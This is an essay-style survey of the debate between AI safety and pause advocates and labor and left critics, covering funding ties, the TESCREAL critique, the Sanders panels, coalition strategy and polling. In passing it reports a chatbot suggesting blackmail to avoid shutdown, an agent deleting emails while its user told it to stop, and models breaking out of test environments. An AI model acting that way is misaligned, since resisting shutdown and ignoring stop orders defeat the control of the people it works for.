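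The critics' preferred remedy is more control for workers, and AI Now calls worker organizing the clearest path. Merchant's example is the contract of the PEN Guild, a union of journalists at Politico, which requires management to give notice and consult before introducing AI that would seriously affect their work. He says management broke the agreement, and the union has challenged the breach. Smith (2026) reports in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that members of the New York Times Guild rallied in May 2026 for AI protections along with better pay and health care. Such contracts govern how a single employer deploys AI. They would not stop an AI company from training a system it could not control, which is what the safety movement most wants to prevent.

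### The safety movement's ties to the AI companies

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, argues that the safety movement helped start the race it now warns about. The main example in Torres's 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the movement's largest donors. Tallinn invested in DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2011, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In 2021 he led the $124 million funding round that helped Anthropic get started, and put in $25 million himself. Two years later he was among the first to sign the institute's letter asking AI laboratories to pause. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that the Anthropic investment has since made him a billionaire.

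The movement's thinkers, as well as its donors, helped AI companies get started. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis later asked Thiel for money at Thiel's house, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres acknowledges that Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, but DeepMind's history supports the remark.

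Torres blames the belief that careful people should build AGI before anyone else does, and compares those who hold it to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says everyone will drown unless he becomes captain. After Coxon's post, Merchant (2026) similarly asked in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* why companies that believed AI had even an outside chance of killing everyone were still building it.

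Torres goes too far in suggesting that there would probably be no race without the movement. According to AI Now's history, the largest technology companies drove development because bigger systems worked better and these companies could afford to build them. The two accounts are partly compatible. Conferences and early donations probably sped up the founding of DeepMind and Anthropic, but Google and Microsoft would have had commercial reasons to pursue AI anyway.

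Pause advocates make much the same complaint as Torres, and they protest outside Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. It would be unfair to blame these campaigners for Tallinn's investment, but the movement's investors and protesters aren't entirely separate groups, because Tallinn also co-founded the institute that organized the best-known call for a pause.

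### Wealth and influence

Anthropic's listing has made the objection about money more urgent. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the company now employs many new millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Much of this money may go to causes other than AI safety, but Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expected the listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies to transform effective altruism, which was still recovering from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to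 the movement.

The critics complain that a small and very rich group can pay for research, fellowships and lobbying that influence what politicians worry about, while translators and warehouse workers have no comparable fund. This is a reasonable complaint about democracy, but it has no bearing on whether the extinction argument is correct. That argument also runs against Tallinn's financial interests, since he would lose a great deal of money if governments halted Anthropic's work.

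Funding is more likely to affect which remedies an organization proposes. A group that depends on donations of Anthropic shares may find it easier to ask for safety tests than for a halt that would make those shares worthless. A critic could check this by comparing what groups with and without such money ask governments to do.

### The TESCREAL critique

Another objection is that many founders of the safety movement want superintelligence in the end. Torres developed this critique with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs that they treat as one tradition:

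- **Transhumanism** is the aim of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits.
- **Extropianism** is an optimistic and largely libertarian form of transhumanism that grew up in California.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that AI will begin to redesign itself and transform the world, and that people should help to bring this about.
- **Cosmism** is the hope of spreading intelligence through space.
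- **Rationalism** here means the program of the community around LessWrong, which tries to reason more accurately.
- **Effective altruism** is the charitable movement that Tallinn has helped to fund.
- **Longtermism** is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that people in this tradition imagine enhanced or digital beings who will succeed humanity and fill the universe, and that the wish for such a future drives much of the effort to build AGI. They trace the tradition to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also ranked human beings and hoped to breed better ones. In their view, people who want to build AI as fast as possible and people who first want to make it safe disagree more about how to reach this future than about whether to pursue it. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems for specific tasks instead, because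 engineers can test whether such systems are safe.

Torres applies the critique to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig attack on their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book urges humanity not to build superintelligence. But in 2024 their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do it safely. Torres also reports that Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram he was not concerned about being replaced by a better organism, only "that the organism won't be better".

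Torres explains how someone can say this and still campaign against extinction. He distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out whether or not it leaves successors, from final extinction, in which it leaves none. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction, because they would count posthuman descendants as part of humanity. A reader who joins their campaign to save the human species might therefore be helping people who would accept its replacement.

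The quotations show that Yudkowsky hopes for a posthuman future, but they are weaker evidence of deceit. The institute published its view in its own report, although Torres is right that readers of the book could easily miss it. In the harshest quotation, Yudkowsky says he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other, but he also says that nobody faces that choice. And the critique doesn't apply to everyone who fears loss of control, since a person can accept the extinction argument and still find the idea of digital descendants repellent.

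Torres does accept much of it, agreeing in the same essay that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubting that one is close. Torres also thinks nobody could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself, and so favors a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares think control is possible in principle. All three now want governments to stop the race, but they would disagree about what to do if researchers announced that they had solved the control problem. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement leaves room for development to resume at that point, whereas Torres would still oppose it.

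### The podcast about Bernie Sanders

In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) want no alliance with the movement. They recorded the podcast episode on May 4, 2026 with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy specialist at Northeastern University, and played clips from a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had held the week before. The panel included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. Sanders said the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", and asked why countries had not agreed to a treaty on AI, as they did on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

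All three speakers were disappointed because they had admired his record on labor. A few weeks earlier, Maréchal had gone to a press conference he held with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. She thought they described the threat to working people very well. Hanna complained that he mentioned labor and data centers only in asides at the panel.

Maréchal made two objections to the nuclear comparison. Nuclear weapons exist and governments have tested them, whereas superintelligence does not exist. Everyone who debates nuclear weapons also understands that people decide how many to build and when to use them, but the panel treated the AI itself as the danger, which in her view excused the people behind it. Bender added that in nuclear treaties governments make promises about their own actions, while an AI treaty would require them to make promises about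 private companies.

Maréchal's point about agency is a good reason not to rely on the comparison, but it doesn't answer the panel's warning. Krueger was talking about AI agents that could operate for long periods without human oversight, so he was arguing that AI would differ from a bomb in this respect. Bender's objection is weaker, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges governments to regulate private chemical companies and admit inspectors to their plants.

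Maréchal also warned against what she called the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy". Sanders knows that technology companies do harm, and effective altruists are fighting the industry's right wing, so progressives in Washington conclude that effective altruists must be their friends. She thinks this mistake is easier to make because effective altruists are funding fellowships, think tanks and congressional campaigns. Bender said that neither effective altruists nor the industry's right wing represents the interests of most people on the planet. Maréchal replied that effective altruists claim to represent billions of people who have not been born.

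Some of Maréchal's colleagues in progressive nonprofits want to work with the safety movement anyway. They think the same policies could reduce discrimination, poverty and the risk of extinction, and that they can teach their new allies to care about all three. Maréchal told them this is impossible because the extinction risk is "made up". Hanna said the movement's bills also leave no room for others, citing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

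Maréchal's refusal depends on a certainty that the evidence doesn't support. She said there was an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the extinction argument, but Hinton and Bengio accept that the risk is serious, and the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found no such consensus. The speakers were also too quick to dismiss claims about what AI can do. Hanna called it "bullshit" when Krueger said that leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code, yet by late 2026 AI was writing most of their code. On the left, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) responded to that year's reports about AI's destructive power by urging readers to be afraid and calling for aggressive regulation.

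The critics' warning about allies is stronger than their dismissal of the risk, because it would still apply if the risk were real. Groups can support the same law for different reasons, but when legislators ask for a compromise, somebody has to decide which demands to drop, and the partner funding the campaign usually has more say. Maréchal conceded that after listening to people who want AI at any speed, it can be refreshing to hear from people who think mass death is bad, though Hanna replied that this was a low bar.

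## How safety and pause advocates see the labor critics

Nathalie Maréchal won't work with the safety movement because she thinks its main fear is made up. Many people in the movement accept that employers may use AI to cut jobs and pay, but hesitate to work with the labor critics because they think the critics are preoccupied with the smaller of two dangers. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), posted on LessWrong under the name philh, Phil Hazelden considers job loss worth taking seriously. He believes a superintelligence would kill everyone, but otherwise expects AI to be good for humanity overall.

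### Why they put extinction first

Safety and pause advocates rank extinction above job loss because people could recover from job loss. A country with mass unemployment can tax the companies that caused it, support the people who lost their jobs, and try something else if that fails. Nobody can try again after extinction, so even a small chance of it may deserve more attention than a near-certain loss of jobs. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths. Pause advocates add that no regulator would let an airline or a drug company take a 1% risk of killing its customers.

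The weak point in this calculation is the probability of extinction. If it is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is eight, and job loss matters far more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, although the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts them at 99% or higher. Some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include humanity's loss of control over society, which is closer to what the labor critics fear from a few powerful companies.

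Safety advocates find the charge of doom marketing especially unfair because they began issuing their warnings before there was a product to sell. According to Brookings, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned about superintelligence in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had started even earlier. For years the movement also avoided publicity because, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, its members worried that public attention might set off a race to build the technology they feared. They had some reason to worry, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate OpenAI's founding.

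This history is good evidence that the warnings were sincere, but it doesn't refute Brian Merchant's later argument that sincerity doesn't matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI, partly agrees with the critics. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he says that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help the companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

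Safety advocates also complain that labor critics underrate AI. They think critics judge the technology by what it does badly today and ignore how fast it is improving. They see this mistake in Alex Hanna's dismissal of the claim that AI was writing almost all the code at leading companies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think extinction warnings fail to engage most people partly because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. This bias could explain why someone would misjudge exponential growth, but it isn't evidence that AI is improving exponentially. Nathan Lambert, for example, expects human bottlenecks to slow AI down.

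Some safety communicators do exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, told an audience in Berkeley about a video that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He found another detail deep in the company's paper, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and got 10 million views.

Most AI researchers don't put extinction first either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of written answers that its team sorted by hand. Only about 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their main worry, though more named control or alignment. The other 97% don't necessarily dismiss the risk, since a person can think it is grave and still worry more about something more likely. But the finding makes it harder to blame the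 labor critics' priorities on ignorance of the technology.

### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

People in the safety movement disagree about whether they should work with labor and environmental groups at all. In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book, the policy commentator Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, advised funders and organizations to stay away from mass campaigning. His main argument has four premises:

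1. Most people who want AI regulated have reasons other than extinction, such as jobs, inequality or dislike of technology companies, so a mass movement would have to appeal to those reasons.
2. A movement needs a demand that stays the same, but useful safety policy has to change as the technology changes.
3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction going down, so leaders would have no results to point to when they wanted members to change direction.
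4. Causes that are easier to explain would then take over, and politicians could satisfy the movement with laws that do little about extinction.

He concludes that the movement would probably do more harm than good. Campaigners for road safety could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no such count for AI. He says a movement built around a rule for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded by uniting very different people behind one policy, but nobody could easily turn them toward another issue afterward.

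Leicht's other argument is about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If wealthy safety donors pay to create a movement, opponents can call all such opposition astroturf, meaning a paid campaign disguised as a popular one, and politicians may discount even people who would have objected anyway. Expert groups would suffer too. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart, but safety researchers and protesters often share donors, which may make them harder to distinguish.

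Part of this has come true. By April 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. He could point to the Future of Life Institute's plan to pay creators of AI safety content $100,000 a month, and to popular YouTube videos sponsored by the British group ControlAI. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer also blamed "doomers" for the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, which gave cautious groups another reason to fear mass campaigning. But these accusations will reduce the movement's influence only if politicians believe them, and there is little sign yet that politicians have stopped listening to voters who want regulation.

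Leicht's claim that the movement lacks a lasting demand is less convincing. He wrote that it had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, but pause advocates have one, which is to stop building more powerful AI. That goal doesn't depend on a particular number of computing operations, and the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, published the month after his essay, includes no such number. His objection applies better to the rest of the safety movement, which often asks for transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

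He isn't against labor campaigns as such. He would like separate groups to campaign on work or artists' copyright, and to win particular policy fights without calling themselves part of AI safety. His example is Encode, a youth organization that has campaigned on AI-made child sexual abuse material. Labor critics could easily accept this arrangement, since they would still run their own organizations.

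### The water dispute and the London speeches

Minh Nguyen, who was a climate activist before he moved to AI safety in 2021, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that safety advocates who allied with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation. His example was data centers' water use. Opponents of new data centers often campaign on it, but many safety advocates think the claims are exaggerated, and Hazelden calls the concern "dumb".

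People disagree partly because they are talking about different quantities. Data centers could use a small share of a country's water and still strain the supply of one dry town, so a national figure won't reassure the people who live there. But some claims are either right or wrong, and the two groups can't compromise on those. A safety group that endorses a figure it believes is false damages the reputation for accuracy that Leicht wants to protect. If it corrects the figure in public, it sounds like an expert telling ordinary people they are stupid. Some supporters of a broad movement therefore think these corrections do more harm than good. They would rather talk about something neither group disputes, which is that companies build data centers without caring what the neighbors want.

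Hazelden's own complaint is about his first protest, a march in London on February 28, 2026. PauseAI (2026) organized it with Pull the Plug and other groups that focus on present harms. He thought it was meant to get Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say they would support a global pause under a treaty. Instead he heard one speaker attack monopolies and companies' duty to their shareholders, and another object to nuclear reactors that would power data centers. He felt he had joined "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", and didn't want his presence to count as support for it. He still likes PauseAI and might go to another of its protests, but probably not one it holds jointly with a group he dislikes.

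Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* also supports his description. It reports that PauseAI's leaders did talk about existential risk, but that the speech by Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, "hardly touched on AI". Hazelden thought the attack on monopolies was beside the point, but it was central for a labor critic who worries about concentrated power.

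Another person at the same march, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. They heard "a lot of AI hype" from the speakers and thought extinction talk was the worst possible basis for a popular front. PauseAI had invited groups with different concerns to "make all our voices louder", but both of these people felt that the other group's speeches spoiled the event.

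A narrower demand might have helped. The writer Robin Sloan joined a march that asked companies to pause if their rivals verifiably did the same. He isn't sure the danger is as great as the most worried marchers believe, and he would have skipped a march whose message was just that AI is bad. He went to show that people can still choose which technologies to develop, a reason many neo-Luddite critics would share.

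### The case for a broad movement

Alex McCoy runs outreach to the left for Humans First, a political advocacy group. John Sherman is a former television producer who leads the AI Risk Network and became worried about extinction after reading an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. They gave Transformer similar arguments for working with people who have other complaints about AI:

1. The AI industry has more money and political influence than the safety movement can ever have by itself.
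2. Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and the organized groups that take part will shape them.
3. Extinction warnings alone don't attract enough people to make the safety movement one of those groups.
4. Many more people are already angry about jobs, surveillance, their children's use of chatbots and data centers.

Sherman thinks the safety movement should join labor critics and let their concerns come first at protests. He says existential risk is still his main concern, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio who have never thought about superintelligence but all have a reason to act: the father is uneasy about new AI rules at his office, a data center is going up behind the local school, and the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT.

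Good evidence supports the premise about money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes AI regulation, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. The premise about numbers looks right too. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

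Supporters of a broad movement also say that quiet lobbying has been tried and has fallen short. Insiders helped get safety testing into President Biden's 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act, but President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Even SB 1047, a fairly modest bill, failed after the leading AI companies opposed it. Some members have responded on the movement's forums by calling for work with unions, churches and town meetings. In Pittsburgh, organizers have started a coalition that includes two unions with about 1,000 members each.

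PauseAI's leaders are more careful than Sherman about what holds a coalition together. Felix De Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US, welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions. This rule partly answers Leicht, because newcomers can bring their own reasons without changing the demand. It also excludes a union that wants a say over AI at work but doesn't object to companies training better models. De Simone also wants support from both parties, having seen climate change become a partisan issue in the United States. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. That campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery, much longer than many pause advocates think they have.

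McCoy goes further and says that jobs, surveillance and data centers are "symptoms" of one cause, the billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account. Labor critics would agree with him about the cause. But according to the extinction argument, a superintelligence built by a democratic government would be just as hard to control, so breaking the executives' power wouldn't remove the danger unless it also stopped work on superintelligence.

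Sherman's career supports one of Leicht's points. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

### What the Seismic survey measured

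McCoy and Sherman's argument depends heavily on the claim that the public cares little about extinction. Reports on the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, seem to settle the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the foundation found that existential risk was the public's lowest concern about AI, and Transformer wrote that it came last "across every demographic".

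The published results are less clear-cut. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The press release for its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment, but gives no ranking for extinction.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran a separate test with 1,063 people, all in the United States. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest and children also did well, while existential risk had the lowest average.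 It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test also measured what would make people act, which is different from what worries them. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about unemployment. Because people had to choose between messages, one theme had to finish last even if all of them were persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so wording mattered a great deal. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score.

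Concern about extinction also changes over time. YouGov found that the share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race rose during 2025, while fewer expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. When Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 concerns, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Most of the others were close together, so their exact order means little.

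Still, a campaign needs worry to lead to action. Jacob Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience, but a Fortune article criticized him for naming no project to shut down and suggesting no new law. Focusing on jobs may not easily solve this problem either. People in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Unions exist to connect work with politics, which is a good reason to want them as allies. But people still worry where unions are strong. In Sweden, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) found men and women equally pessimistic about AI's effect on unemployment, although they disagreed about almost everything else.

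Both sides of the dispute over allies can use the Seismic test. If jobs move people more than extinction does, Leicht is probably right that jobs would lead any mass movement, and McCoy is probably right that extinction can't draw large protests without help. The test doesn't rule out Leicht's own approach, which relies on expert advice and general support for regulation rather than a mass movement. The weakness of that approach is that experts don't control the votes. Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that safety advocates would not decide whether one 2026 bill in Congress passed. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections.

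Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a popular movement devoted narrowly to AI safety is a bad idea, but they want a popular movement that starts with jobs and children. They think public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, outside audits and legal liability, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could stall once it had won age limits for chatbots.

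## Left-wing arguments for common cause

Most people who want the safety movement to find allies say it needs more supporters. Some writers and politicians on the left also want it to work with neo-Luddite critics, but because of the danger itself. The science writer Leigh Phillips and Senator Bernie Sanders think AI threatens both workers' livelihoods and humanity's survival. Brian Merchant thinks AI won't exterminate anyone, but he thinks the fear of extinction may strengthen opposition to big technology companies. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls superintelligence a fairy tale but wants intervention because of the damage companies do while trying to build it. Newport isn't a neo-Luddite or especially left-wing, but labor critics could use his argument without changing their minds about extinction.

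### Lovely and Phillips: both dangers are real

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in his early 2024 Jacobin essay, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, that socialists should take the risk of extinction seriously. The essay opens with influential people who seem not to mind the prospect. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, said that "we should not resist succession". These quotations are a good reason to worry about who controls AI, but they aren't evidence that AI could kill everyone.

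Lovely's main argument, summarized in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, is about profit. Lovely argues that an AI system that could do any job would be the worker capitalists dream of, because it would need no wages and could never join a union. If a copy cost a few dollars a day to run, companies would run enormous numbers of them, including some that did AI research and sped up the next generation. By the time a system was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence. Lovely says it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange than such a system.

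In the usual extinction argument, the machine resists being switched off. Lovely adds that its owners would resist too, a claim socialists find easy to believe. When his left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, he replies that this is "not exactly reassuring". If people already can't stop corporations from pursuing profit in ways that harm everyone else, they have little reason to expect that they could stop something far more capable.

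He warned that socialists were "ceding their seat at the table" by not thinking seriously about what future systems could do. He also thought that the bitter argument between people worried about extinction and people worried about existing harms obscured a more important conflict between those who want AI to earn more money and those who want it to be "more human". This framing is useful for inviting people into a coalition, but it doesn't specify what they should ask for. A pause advocate and a translator could both want AI to be "more human" and still disagree about whether anyone should build a better model.

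Lovely returned to the subject in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Its summary lists both "extreme labor market disruption" and security dangers as existential risks. This wording makes the two groups' concerns sound closer than they are, since the safety movement normally uses that term only for extinction or a permanent loss of control.

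Phillips (2026) wrote *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* after Coxon's post had divided the left. Richard Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" on X, and the left-wing magazine publisher Nathan Robinson had asked how AI would kill everyone. Phillips grants that their suspicion is reasonable, since Silicon Valley had already oversold cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse. Earlier generations had also been told that overpopulation, tiny self-copying robots or black holes from a particle accelerator would doom them.

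Phillips answers that people misremember the story of the boy who cried wolf. The boy raises false alarms, the villagers stop listening, and then a real wolf comes. So a history of false alarms is a reason to check the next one carefully. He also lists the Y2K bug among the false alarms, but it is a poor example, because programmers spent years repairing software before 2000. The warning may have looked false afterward because people had acted on it.

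The fable of the boy who cried wolf can't prove that the danger is real this time, so Phillips cites people and institutions that don't sell AI, whose warnings can't be explained as marketing. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about risks to the banking system. The British government's AI Security Institute has shifted its focus from ethical concerns toward cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. Phillips also cites whistleblowers and independent academics.

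These witnesses make it hard to dismiss every warning as advertising. But Bailey's warning is about banks and is not evidence of an extinction risk, nor does Phillips claim it is. He says a reader can doubt extinction and still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the skeptics admit. That view gives good reason to support independent testing and a power to block dangerous releases, but less reason to support a permanent ban on superintelligence.

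Phillips didn't settle the argument even at his own magazine, Jacobin, which had published Seymour's essay on doomsaying as a sales pitch the day before. A week later it published Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), which put present harms first. According to its opening caption, overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. If that is right, safety advocates who exaggerate AI's abilities could add to the harms that labor critics want to stop.

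### Whether unions would join

The caption under Phillips's essay in Jacobin proposes a "pincer movement" of labor power and state regulation. It also warns the left against treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" and blue-collar workers as class traitors. The blue-collar workers in question are construction workers, many of whom build data centers.

Unions don't yet agree on what they want. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly taking opposite sides on new data centers. At a convention of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, leaders complained that politicians were doing too little about AI. But they also opposed the moratorium on data center construction that Sanders supports, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Merchant told the newsletter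 Understanding AI that the head of the federation probably couldn't say clearly what AI policy should be.

Unions have had more success in contract negotiations. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* recounts that after the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors gained control over digital replicas of themselves and studios agreed not to replace writers with AI. In 2024, the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. So a union can support safety legislation after winning protection for its own members. It is much harder to ask construction workers to give up jobs they have now because of a danger they may not believe in.

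An activist writing in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, suggests a narrower moratorium that might reduce this conflict. It would cover only new facilities and chips meant for training the largest models, and would last until their developers met safety, environmental and labor standards. Companies could still build data centers for hospitals, universities and ordinary computing.

The activist had long considered AI less urgent than war or climate change, but changed their mind after AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026. The essay raises a good question about whom an AI system should be aligned with. A system that perfectly obeyed a dictator or a profit-seeking company could still be terrible for everyone else. The labor critics' demand for democratic control responds to this problem, which alignment research can't solve by itself, but such control works only if the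 system does what it is told.

### How Sanders came to talk about extinction

Sanders is the best-known American politician to argue that both dangers are real, and he started with jobs. Despite its headline, Gizmodo's 2025 interview with him, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, was mostly about workers, billionaires and a 32-hour working week. He also said that very knowledgeable people had told him they feared losing control of AI.

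The order was similar when he appeared on CNN that December. He warned about the billionaires behind AI and the jobs it might eliminate, and also noted that some experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence soon (The Washington Times, 2025). In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. On February 20 he and Representative Ro Khanna held a town hall at Stanford titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or The People?" (San José Spotlight, 2026). At a press conference on March 25 he listed the economy, democracy, privacy and emotional well-being, and then "even our very survival".

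By the April 29 panel, survival had become the main subject. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders began with estimates that tens of millions of Americans could lose their jobs within ten years. He went on to mental health, surveillance and elections, then said that the prospect of people losing control of AI smarter than themselves could be even more frightening.

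He asked the four panelists whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%. None of them thought so. Max Tegmark said the risk of ending civilization was probably a lot higher than 20% if companies carried on without regulation. He told the audience to visit the Washington zoo and see whether the smartest species was in the cages. David Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acted. As a small present-day example, he described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI agent to tidy her inbox and found that it kept deleting her emails while she told it to stop.

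Labor critics might prefer the answer given by Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. He said a catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, because people already think AI understands more than it does and could trust it with decisions it shouldn't make. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who attacked the panel on their podcast, also think people overestimate how much these systems understand.

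Krueger told the panel that surveys show most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. Lovely gives a slightly lower share from the 2022 survey, nearly half. The surveys show that the fear is common among researchers, but not how any of them arrived at a number.

The panel also drew attacks from the right, mainly because two of the speakers were Chinese. Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that he closed the event by describing "a global crisis dealing with the survival of the human race".

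Sanders kept his older politics, and the New Statesman (2026) noted that he had gone from attacking "oligarchs" to "AI oligarchs". When he proposed a ban on superintelligence on September 3, he wrote that a handful of Big Tech oligarchs should not decide the future of humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he also argued that if company leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, society would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that he then arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers.

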